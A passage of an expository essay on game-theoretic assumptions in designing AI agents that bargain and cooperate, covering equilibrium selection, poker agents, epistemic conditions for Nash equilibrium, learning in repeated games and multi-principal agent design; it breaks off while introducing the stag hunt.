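# Game-theoretic rationality assumptions in the design of AI agents that bargain and cooperate

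## Why game theory rarely tells an agent what to do

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Economists use it to analyse auctions and pricing, and computer scientists use it to build AI agents that trade, negotiate or work alongside other agents. Each agent acts for a principal, the person, firm or state whose interests it should serve. The agent's designer would like to describe a situation mathematically and calculate the right way to play. This is possible for one class of games. For most games in which there is something to bargain over, the calculation gives a list of possible outcomes, and the designer has to assume something about the other players to narrow the list to one choice.

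### Two small games

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and it reflects everything the player cares about, including the welfare of others. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions, and a mixed strategy chooses them at random with fixed probabilities. Game theorists call a player rational if it maximises its expected payoff, which is the average payoff over outcomes, weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is.

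In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends each pick a concert without talking to each other. Both would rather be together than apart, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. One friend, called Row, chooses a row of the table, and the other, called Column, chooses a column. Row gets the first number in the cell where their choices meet, and Column gets the second.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
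| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Row thinks Column will choose Bach with probability q, going to Bach earns Row 3q on average and going to Stravinsky earns 2(1 − q), so a rational Row goes to Bach whenever q is above 2/5. The definition of rationality determines Row's action given a belief about Column, but it doesn't specify where that belief comes from.

The standard way to close that gap is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Bach or Stravinsky has three: both friends go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. The third, mixed equilibrium is stable because it leaves each friend indifferent between the concerts. If Row picks Bach with probability 3/5, Column earns 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from Bach and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from Stravinsky. But the friends miss each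 other 52% of the time and average only 1.2 each, whereas going to either concert together would give each at least 2.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Both shared concerts are Pareto-optimal, but the mixed equilibrium is not. If the friends can talk beforehand, they face a bargaining problem, which consists of several Pareto-optimal agreements that they rank differently and a disagreement point, the payoffs they get if they reach no agreement (here, say, 0 each). Neither Nash equilibrium nor Pareto-optimality favours one concert over the other. A bargaining solution is an additional rule that picks one agreement, and the designer has to supply it because the game does not.

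The friends could also toss a coin and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, for an average payoff of 2.5 each. Neither gains by ignoring the coin as long as the other obeys it. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their moves on a shared signal. The general definition also covers a mediator who gives each player a private recommendation. It requires that no player who has heard its own recommendation would do better by disobeying while the others obey theirs.

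Agents that learn by playing against each other can arrive at correlated play without a coin, because the shared history of their moves works as the signal. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that when one of these agents later meets strangers, it loses the signal and keeps only how often it used to take each action. For the two friends, that means each independently choosing Bach half the time. They then meet on only half of all evenings and average 1.25. The pair of strategies is also no longer an equilibrium, because Row would do better by always going to Bach against a partner who picks at random.

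Chicken raises the price of a wrong guess. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve.

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

There are again three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. The third is mixed. If Column dares with probability p, daring gives Row an average of −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p, and swerving gives p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. These are equal at p = 1/6. When both drivers dare with that probability, they crash once in 36 encounters on average, and each averages about 2.67. Mutual swerving is Pareto-optimal and gives each driver 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver would gain 2 by daring. A traffic light that picks at random which driver goes first produces a correlated equilibrium, in which each driver also averages 3 and there are no crashes.

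Now put two separately built agents on this road, each carrying the "Dare" half of a perfectly good equilibrium. Each gets −9.

### The exception

This trouble doesn't arise in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each such game has a value, v. Row has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever Column does, and Column has a strategy that holds Row to at most v on average whatever Row does. The equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that provide these guarantees.

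It follows that strategies from different equilibria can be combined. If Row plays its strategy from one equilibrium and Column plays its strategy from another, Row earns at least v, because its own strategy guarantees that much, and at most v, because Column's strategy caps it there. So Row earns exactly v, neither side can improve on that alone, and the new pair is also an equilibrium. Nash called games with this property of interchangeability solvable. A designer who computes any equilibrium of such a game can give the agent its strategy from that equilibrium without considering which one the opponent has in mind. An opponent who doesn't play an equilibrium strategy can do no better than one who does.

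In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. This guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but it also keeps them from winning on average, even against a weak opponent. In more complex games, an equilibrium player can win on average because opponents make mistakes that hurt them even when the player isn't trying to exploit them. Brown and Sandholm (2019) observe that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect an opponent's weaknesses. They tentatively suggest that people learned to beat the early champion programs in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so the programs may have lacked the guarantee against losing on average.

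Two-player zero-sum interactions are common in recreational games but "very rare in real life", according to Facebook AI (2019), whose researchers worked with Carnegie Mellon University on poker.

### Three players

*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) gives a short argument that von Neumann's result for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to three players. Take any two-player game and add a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. In Bach or Stravinsky, the dummy gets −5 when the friends meet and 0 when they miss each other. The game is now zero-sum, but the friends still face the same dilemma. The same construction shows that computing an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as computing one for an arbitrary two-player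 game, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

The dummy player is somewhat artificial, but the same problem arises in games where all three players have real decisions. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a majority vote in which each of three players picks 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone gets 0; otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third player gets −1. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking 1. An agent that follows the all-0 equilibrium against two opponents who follow the all-1 equilibrium loses 1 every round, though all three are playing equilibrium strategies. An agent that randomises by picking each number half the time still loses 1/2 on average, whether its opponents both pick 0 or both pick 1, and any other fixed mixture does worse in one of those two cases.

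Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game. The players all choose their places on a ring at the same moment, and each tries to keep its distance from the rest. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, and there are infinitely many ways to be evenly spaced. Suppose instead that the ring has only twelve spots, like the hours on a clock, and there are three agents. There are then four evenly spaced arrangements, one of which is 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. If each agent chooses an arrangement at random and then a random place in it, each is equally likely to land on any of the twelve spots. Once the first agent has a spot, the second must land on one of 2 spots out of 12, and the third must land on the 1 that remains. The chance of both is 2/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 72. So although each agent has correctly solved for an equilibrium, their separate choices fail to form one about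 99% of the time.

The twelve spots come from the original contest, described in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011). The contest uses different scoring. A player with a spot to itself earns the sum of the distances to its neighbours on either side, and the three payoffs always add up to 24, so even spacing is not the only equilibrium. A designer still faces the same difficulty, because strategies taken from different equilibria can combine into very bad outcomes.

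### What worked in poker anyway

Brown and Sandholm faced this problem when they built Pluribus, an agent for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They dropped the goal of satisfying a solution concept, which is a rule, such as Nash equilibrium, that singles out certain ways of playing a game. They saw none that convincingly fixed the failings of equilibrium with more than two players, so they aimed to beat strong humans consistently and measured whether Pluribus did.

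Pluribus still used the method that finds equilibria in two-player poker. It started from random play against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, the algorithm calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and shifted probability towards the better ones. The average strategy is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a game with six players. During real play, Pluribus refined this precomputed strategy by searching a limited way ahead. Beyond that limit it relied on a loose model of the other players, which assumed that each would continue with one of four strategies: the precomputed one, or a version of it tilted towards folding, calling or raising.

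Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands of poker at tables with five professionals, with a standard error of 25. The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. This is a high win rate for the format, though it is slightly less than two standard errors from zero. When five copies of Pluribus played against a single professional, the professionals lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

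Self-play probably does this well without guarantees because of the structure of poker. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good hold'em players stay in a region of the game that is close to a bundle of separate two-player games, one for each pair, each with payoffs summing to a constant. They prove that if an equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium within every pair, a strategy learned in self-play can lose only a bounded amount against new opponents. Hold'em is too large to check, so they tested three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. For the strategies that self-play produced, the bundle matched the real payoffs to within 0.009 on average, and the strategies were within 0.004 of equilibrium in each pair. The fit was far worse for a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on shared conventions, and self-play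 strategies do badly with new partners in that game. This is compatible with Facebook AI's own account, in which poker gives players little room to communicate or collude, and existing self-play methods fail to find a good strategy in some very simple coordination games.

Pluribus's success is good evidence about games that resemble poker, but it shouldn't reassure us about the coordination game Bach or Stravinsky.

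A 2018 experiment by Ganzfried and colleagues supports equilibrium play more directly. They used three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards, one betting round and a single permitted bet, because it is small enough to find an exact equilibrium. They entered an equilibrium agent against ten programs that students had written for a class, using approaches that included neural networks, opponent modelling and hand-written rules. Every grouping of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each seating order. The equilibrium agent finished first with about 281,000 chips, ahead of about 254,000 for the best student program.

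So an equilibrium strategy can do well without a guarantee. But the game has infinitely many equilibria, and the experimenters had to choose one. They used one that earlier work had identified as having the best worst case against opponents who also play an equilibrium from the same known family. Student programs have no particular reason to do that. Ganzfried and colleagues acknowledge that a result from one game need not carry over to others.

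In a follow-up experiment, equilibrium was more useful as a first guess about other players than as a strategy to follow to the end. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) added an agent that plays an equilibrium for the first 100 hands, estimates its opponents' strategies from what it observes, and then plays the best response to that estimate. It won 0.048 chips per hand, while three exact equilibrium agents won 0.037, 0.035 and 0.030. Two of the student programs also finished ahead of the weakest equilibrium agent. The modelling agent started from the guess that its opponents played close to an equilibrium. When it started from a guess centred on random play instead, it lost 0.054 chips per hand and finished second to last out of fourteen.

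Hold'em also makes multi-player agents look stronger than they are, because most players fold early and many hands become two-player contests. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using Liar's Poker, in which everyone stays in until the end. Players hold private digits and take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands. The winner of the bidding collects one unit from each opponent, or pays one to each if the bid was too high. The paper's agent, Solly, learned a reduced version with three digits per hand by self-play. Against two veteran Wall Street players, it averaged +0.17 units per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.15. *Beyond Reasoning* describes this as elite human level. That is fair in that the result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, but 100 hands are too few to reveal a modest gap in either direction.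 Opponents trained specifically to exploit two frozen copies of Solly earned about 0.25 units per round, and a better exploiter might earn more.

The most useful result for a designer comes from a side experiment with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer models have since replaced. In two-player games, Solly beat o3 by 9 units per hundred hands. At a table with two copies of o3, one copy won 15 per hundred rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues attribute this to the two copies playing alike. Each bids close to its true hand, so one copy's bids reveal its cards to the other, which profits because of where it sits. They call these tests preliminary, and a loss of 3 is about one standard error in their two-player matches. Still, Solly's advantage over o3 disappeared when a second copy joined the game, even though Solly's strategy had not changed.

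### Predicting players and designing one

An economist who uses Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour claims that if the players have settled into a stable pattern, it will be an equilibrium. The claim may be wrong, and whether players reach an equilibrium depends on what they know and believe about one another. But the concept suits predictions about all the players together, because an equilibrium is a property of the whole set of strategies. An agent's designer chooses only one strategy and has no control over the rest. Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, but as Ge and colleagues remark, that means little to an individual player, who has no prior reason to think the others are playing it.

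An agent could stop predicting the other player and choose the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, as in the zero-sum case. In Bach or Stravinsky, Row can guarantee an expected payoff of 1.2 by choosing Bach with probability 2/5. In the mixed equilibrium, Row chooses Bach with probability 3/5, which yields only 0.8 against a Column who always chooses Stravinsky. But 1.2 is well below the 2 or more that Row gets when the players coordinate. In Chicken, the best guarantee is 1, from always swerving, and an opponent who notices will dare every time and hold the agent to that payoff. An agent meant to cooperate gives up most of the possible gains by playing safe.

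The alternative is to specify which opponents the agent is designed for. MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's vulnerability as its payoff with the partners it trained with, minus its worst payoff against some specified set of other partners. If Row always goes to Bach, its vulnerability is 3 when the set contains every possible Column and 0 when the set contains only Columns who also go to Bach, so the same strategy's vulnerability depends on which opponents the designer assumes. Ge and colleagues find that an agent needs some such assumption even to secure an average share of the winnings in a symmetric game with more than two players. No method can secure that share in every such game unless the opponents all use the same strategy and change it only slowly, and even then the agent has to model them.

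The other players may also be reacting to the agent. In a trial tournament that Zinkevich ran before the lemonade contest, a program that stayed on one spot for the whole game beat a variety of sophisticated competitors. Zinkevich and colleagues do not analyse why, but a player that never moves is easy to plan around, and a partner usually does best by settling directly opposite. In the contest itself, where each game lasted 100 simulated days, two of the three stands were opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010, compared with 22.9% for random play. Different teams had written these programs, and the rules did not specify which of the many arrangements to use.

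## Stating what the agent assumes about the others' reasoning

An agent in Bach or Stravinsky needs a belief about where its counterpart will go. The designer can try to derive that belief from an assumption about how the counterpart reasons. Some assumptions are strong enough to produce an equilibrium, but it is hard to see why they would be true of two agents from different firms.

The weakest assumption is common knowledge of rationality, which means that all the players are rational, all of them know this, all know that all know it, and so on without end. Bernheim and Pearce separately worked out the consequences in 1984. The first step is to remove every action that is not a best reply to any belief about what the other players will do. The next is to remove every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining actions, and to repeat this until no more can be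 removed. Game theorists call the surviving actions rationalizable.

If Row could also stay at home for a payoff of 1, this procedure would remove that option, because one of the two concerts is worth at least 1.2 on average whatever Row believes about Column's choice. But it removes nothing from the original game. Row can choose Bach expecting Column to be there, because Column expects Row to be there, and so on without contradiction. The same reasoning can support Stravinsky, so two rational friends can end up alone at different concerts. Similarly, two rational drivers in Chicken will crash if each expects the other to give way.

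### When beliefs form an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much more the players would have to know for a Nash equilibrium. They say a player knows a fact if the player assigns it probability 1, and a fact is mutually known if every player knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. A player's conjecture is its probability distribution over what the others will do. On this account, a mixed strategy for Row describes the other players' uncertainty about what Row will do, so nobody has to randomise.

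If two players mutually know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge is not needed. Column knows Row's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that Row is rational, so any action that Column thinks Row might choose must be a best reply to Row's conjecture. The same argument applies to Row's conjecture about Column. Each conjecture therefore puts weight only on best replies to the other, which is what an equilibrium requires.

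The result is of limited use to a designer because it takes the conjectures as given, and the designer still has to find out where they come from. Suppose both friends know that Row thinks Column will choose Stravinsky with probability 3/5, and that Column thinks Row will choose Bach with probability 3/5. All the conditions hold and the conjectures form the mixed equilibrium, but the friends can still go to different concerts. The conditions would also hold if each friend were certain that the other would choose Bach, or if each were certain that the other would choose Stravinsky.

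With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players need a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have observed different things. Each player must know the payoffs and know that all the players are rational, and the players' conjectures must be common knowledge. The common prior must also give positive probability to these knowledge conditions holding together. Then all the other players hold the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

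Aumann and Brandenburger give examples to show that none of these assumptions can be dropped. In one, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if their pennies match, and Colin wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can choose West, which gives him a payoff of 3 if the pennies match and 0 otherwise, or East, which always gives him 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, so Matt's expected payoff from West is 1.5 and he chooses East.

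Suppose Rowena and Colin now play in one of three rooms, and they know which one. Matt doesn't know the room, but he sees a light whose colour depends on the room and on whether the pennies match. In every room, each penny is equally likely to show heads or tails. All three players start from the probabilities below.

| Room | Probability | Light if the pennies match | Light if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
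| 1 | 36/52 | red | grey |
| 2 | 12/52 | blue | red |
| 3 | 4/52 | green | blue |

If Matt sees a blue light, either the pennies match in room 2 (probability 6/52) or they differ in room 3 (2/52). He puts the chance of a match at 3/4, which makes West worth 2.25, so he chooses it. A red light leads him to the same belief, because the odds of a match are again three to one (18/52 to 6/52).

Suppose Rowena and Colin are in room 2 and their pennies match. They know the light is red or blue, so they know what Matt believes and that he will choose West. Matt knows they are in room 2 or 3, and in both rooms they regard each other's penny as fair and expect him to choose West. So everyone knows everyone's conjecture. There is also a common prior, rationality is common knowledge, and any two players agree about the third. Yet two fair pennies and West are not an equilibrium, because East gives Matt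 a higher payoff when the pennies are independent.

Equilibrium fails here because the conjectures are not common knowledge. For all Rowena knows, the light is red, and if Matt sees red, he thinks they are probably in room 1, where Rowena and Colin could not tell what he believes. With more rooms, this uncertainty appears only after more steps of reasoning about what others know, so "everyone knows that everyone knows" can hold to any finite depth without producing an equilibrium.

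Dropping the common prior causes the same failure even when the conjectures are common knowledge. Suppose Matt thinks the pennies match with probability 3/4, Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and all three know that they disagree. Rowena could not hold this belief if she shared Matt's prior, because if she chose heads, she would expect Colin to choose heads with probability 3/4.

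### What separately built agents could know

Mutual knowledge of payoffs fails whenever principals keep their valuations private, as they usually do when they bargain. Mutual knowledge of rationality is doubtful too, at least for agents that run on language models. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews experiments in which models made choices inconsistent with the probabilities they had stated, and others in which their choices looked more like noisy sampling than maximisation.

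Aumann and Brandenburger describe a case where someone could know a counterpart's conjecture, though this sounds harder still. A car salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and a customer who has seen them knows how he expects her to bargain. They add that he may not know that she knows, and that they don't want to make too much of the story.

An AI developer could publish the agent's code and training data. Anyone could then calculate what the agent would conclude from given evidence, but not what it has concluded from its principal's private instructions or from dealings they have not seen. They would also need some way to check that the agent they are bargaining with is the published one.

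Shared training data probably gives agents similar priors, but the theorem requires the same prior over everything the players are uncertain about, including one another's private information. A shared origin also makes the agents' choices correlated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several agents that are instances of one base model. Each can treat its own decision as evidence about what the others will decide.

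An agent's assumptions about its counterpart's reasoning can change its choice in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so defection is the only rationalizable action. But if an agent believes that its counterpart will make the same choice as itself with probability s, it expects an average payoff of 3s if it cooperates and 5 − 4s if it defects, so cooperation looks better when s is above 5/7. Evidential decision theory uses this reasoning, judging each action by the payoff the agent expects given that it takes that action. Its main rival, causal decision theory, counts only what the choice brings about, and recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues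 favour the evidential approach for agents of this kind. A designer who builds on a widely used model has to take a position on which theory to apply, as does anyone trying to predict the agent.

Reasoning alike does not help the two friends coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky. Whether the same reasoning leads both to insist on their favourite or both to give way, they go to different concerts.

### Learning from repeated play

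An agent that meets the same counterpart many times might learn what it could not know at the start. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can work in an infinitely repeated game. In their model, each player knows its own payoffs, sees what the others do, updates its beliefs about their strategies by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply to those beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, predictions become accurate along the path of play, and behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need a common prior or any knowledge of one another's payoffs.

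Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, retell a simple case in which the condition holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until its opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who is nearly sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is also a strategy that both consider possible. After the first defection, both players predict each other perfectly and defect forever, so they have learned an equilibrium, though not one that their principals would want.

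It is hard to find a richer set of strategies for which the condition holds, because a player's beliefs have to cover the strategies its opponents might use, and those opponents are choosing best replies to their own beliefs about the player. Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for many games, no set of strategies can at once be learnable, contain good replies to beliefs about the set, and meet a few mild conditions of symmetry and simplicity. In matching pennies, for example, Colin has a reason to avoid any pattern that Rowena can learn to predict, because she will exploit it, and whatever he does instead was not among the patterns she could learn.

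Nachbar's impossibility result covers Bach or Stravinsky, but Kang reports that Norman found a way around it in 2022. In Norman's approach, players need to predict well only in situations that actually arise during play. The impossibility still holds for a narrower class of games, which excludes Bach or Stravinsky because Row gets 3 by openly committing to Bach if Column replies sensibly, more than the 1.2 to which a hostile Column could limit Row.

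Hart and Mas-Colell proved a different negative result in 2003, which does not depend on Bayesian reasoning. They called a rule uncoupled if it adjusts a player's behaviour using only that player's own payoffs and the current state of play. They showed that no deterministic uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one Nash equilibrium. Their earlier work had shown that a simple uncoupled rule, under which players shift towards actions they regret not having taken, leads to correlated equilibrium on average. Agents whose principals keep their payoffs private are uncoupled by default, so it is more realistic to expect correlated equilibrium from them than Nash equilibrium. An agent that has learned correlated play still loses the benefit of that learning when it meets an unfamiliar agent.

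The most complete reply to Nachbar uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. If two programs each try to simulate the other, neither finishes. The oracle avoids this by answering questions about what a program will probably output, even when that program consults the oracle. It can answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, then output the less likely one. The oracle answers with a fair coin toss, and the program outputs heads half the time, so there is no contradiction.

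*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this device to define a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues extended the work and proved that Bayesian players with such beliefs approach equilibrium play in any computable repeated game. Nachbar's argument does not apply because it requires every randomised strategy in the set to have a deterministic stand-in, and some have none.

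The 2016 paper describes its solution as "purely theoretical". A program can approximate a suitable oracle, but nobody can tell how good the approximation is at any given moment. A more serious problem for separately built agents is that all the players must use the same oracle. More than one exists, and the choice determines which consistent set of mutual predictions the players hold. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. The agents therefore still need a shared starting point, which learning was supposed to replace. Even a shared oracle does not determine what kind of equilibrium they reach. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two such learners need not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The outcome depends on their priors and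 on chance.

Meulemans and colleagues bring these results closer to current AI systems by extending the oracle construction to agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. These agents converge to a type of equilibrium in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

In Kang's model, an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent at random, with probability proportional to the hypothesis's credibility, and plans as if it were true. The agent does not have to choose an exact best reply. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. An agent that predicts only its opponent's next move still reaches an equilibrium of the single-round game, but should generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. Kang tested these predictions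 with the open model Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games and reports that the results agree with the theory.

This is weak evidence about agents from different firms. Each agent in the experiments played against a copy of itself, which makes a grain of truth easiest to achieve, and the proof assumes that condition. Kang also counts any Nash equilibrium as a success, even one in which two agents defect against each other forever. The theorem guarantees only eventual convergence, and in Chicken each side loses 9 in every crash before then.

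### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

If agents can't rely on shared assumptions by default, their principals might arrange some. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats deployment as a game in which each principal chooses an agent to deploy. Clifton would like to guarantee that the agents' behaviour maximises some measure of welfare that the principals accept, such as the sum of their payoffs, and that no principal could gain by deploying a different agent, given what the others have deployed.

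One obstacle is equilibrium selection. Clifton's example is a repeated, lopsided game of Chicken. When the first driver dares and the second swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. When the second dares and the first swerves, the first gets −1.5 and the second gets 2. Taking turns gives them averages of 1.75 and 0.5. If the second driver instead dares twelve times for every seven times the first does, each averages about 0.9. Either scheme can be an equilibrium if the drivers punish departures from it, and either could pass for fair. If two firms train their agents to follow different schemes, the agents could still crash when they meet.

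The other obstacle is prior selection. The standard solution for games with private information assumes a common prior, and Clifton sees no reason to expect agents with different developers to share one. Suppose a Threatener demands resources from a Target, which cannot tell whether the Threatener has really committed to carrying out its threat. Giving in would cost the Target 4, and the threat would cost it 10 if carried out, so the Target gives in only if it puts the chance of a real commitment above 0.4. If the Threatener thinks the Target's estimate is 0.6, it expects the Target to give in, and it commits. But if the estimate is actually 0.2, the Target refuses, and the Threatener carries out a threat that leaves both worse off.

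A common prior prevents the destruction, though it doesn't protect the Target from extortion. If both sides use 0.2, the Threatener sees that threatening is pointless, and if both use 0.6, the Target pays.

Clifton proposes three remedies, which require different amounts of cooperation. The principals could build a single agent together, build separate agents but agree on the whole set of designs, or agree only on procedures for choosing an equilibrium and a prior in the most dangerous encounters. Clifton suggests that the principals agree on a formula for how well an estimate fits the evidence that both sides have seen. If they agree on squared error, and the shared record shows that agents carried out 6 of 20 refused threats, both agents use 0.3 as the probability that a refused threat will be carried out. Averaging the estimates that the agents report would not be enough, because the Target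 would gain by understating its own.

In the comments on the post, a commenter who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, argued that principals who can coordinate this closely might as well deploy one agent, and that the real problem is that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. The commenter also worried that reasoning about optimal agents encourages solutions that won't work for real ones, and doubted that agents which must sometimes punish each other maximise welfare. Clifton replied that optimal play always depends on the other players, so something has to select among the equilibria. Another reply was that principals may be able to agree on a prior and a selection rule even when they couldn't specify behaviour for every situation in advance. This seems right, and it makes the third remedy the most practical of Clifton's proposals.

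Michael Dennis, also in the comments, pointed out that an agent can have well-defined beliefs about its partner's beliefs without a common prior, as long as the agents agree on which worlds are possible. The agent may then have to track many levels of each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs, and a common prior would make most of those levels redundant.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

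More data about the counterpart won't always show why it behaves as it does. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Clifton considers the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a share of a pot and a Responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A Responder who has always turned down offers below 0.2 of the pot might dislike unfair treatment, or might be building a reputation for toughness that will bring better offers later. If the dislike is worth 0.15 and the reputation 0.05, the Responder rejects anything below 0.2. It would reject the same offers if the two values were swapped, so an observer couldn't tell the explanations apart however many games it saw.

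Now suppose a Proposer plays this Responder once, and both know they will not play again. Reputation no longer matters, so the Responder will accept anything above 0.05 if the reputation explanation is true, or anything above 0.15 if the Responder dislikes unfairness. Suppose also that the Proposer started out 90% confident in the reputation explanation and the data has not changed that. Offering just over 0.05 earns about 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 on average, whereas offering just over 0.15 earns about 0.85 for certain. The Proposer therefore makes the lower offer, and if the Responder does dislike unfairness, both get nothing.

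An agent that learns to predict its counterpart along the path of play, as in Kalai and Lehrer's model, is exposed to this problem as soon as the situation changes. Clifton adds that the problem is worse between strategic agents than when a machine tries to infer a person's preferences. There are more models to consider, since each agent may be modelling the others' models, and an agent may deliberately hide its motives through its behaviour. He recommends choosing the agent's initial beliefs carefully and using methods that let it weigh many explanations at once. Observing the counterpart in different conditions would also help where possible. In this example, a few anonymous one-off games would separate the two explanations.

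### One agent for two principals

A single joint agent removes the need for two agents to predict each other, but the principals may still disagree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that an obvious design, in which the agent maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their expected payoffs, can leave both worse off by their own estimates.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With roughly equal fixed weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and Alice and Bob each get 20. But both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

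Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal agent must work this way in general. It must judge each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability those beliefs gave to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting the cake in half scores (0.9 + 0.1) × 20 = 20. The agent keeps shifting priority towards whoever predicts better. After three such independent observations, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's. When the principals have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the fixed-weight design is correct.

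The robot is in effect settling a bet between the principals, at least one of whom is mistaken. However often the cake looks red, the two payoffs under this policy add up to 30, compared with 40 from cutting the cake in half. The policy is Pareto-optimal only in the sense that each principal, judging by their own beliefs, would agree to it.

Critch assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree, and he calls this assumption critical. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him. The theorem does not set the starting weights. Even a robot that ignores Bob completely is Pareto-optimal, so the principals still have to bargain over the weights. Critch notes that Alice may try to get a larger weight by exaggerating how well she could do without a deal.

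## Choosing among equilibria in training

An agent that learns by playing settles into some way of playing, even if its designer never considered which equilibrium that belongs to. In their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to work out which equilibrium rational players should choose. They used two criteria that conflict in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each decide, without talking, whether to hunt stag or hare. It takes both of them to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

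| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

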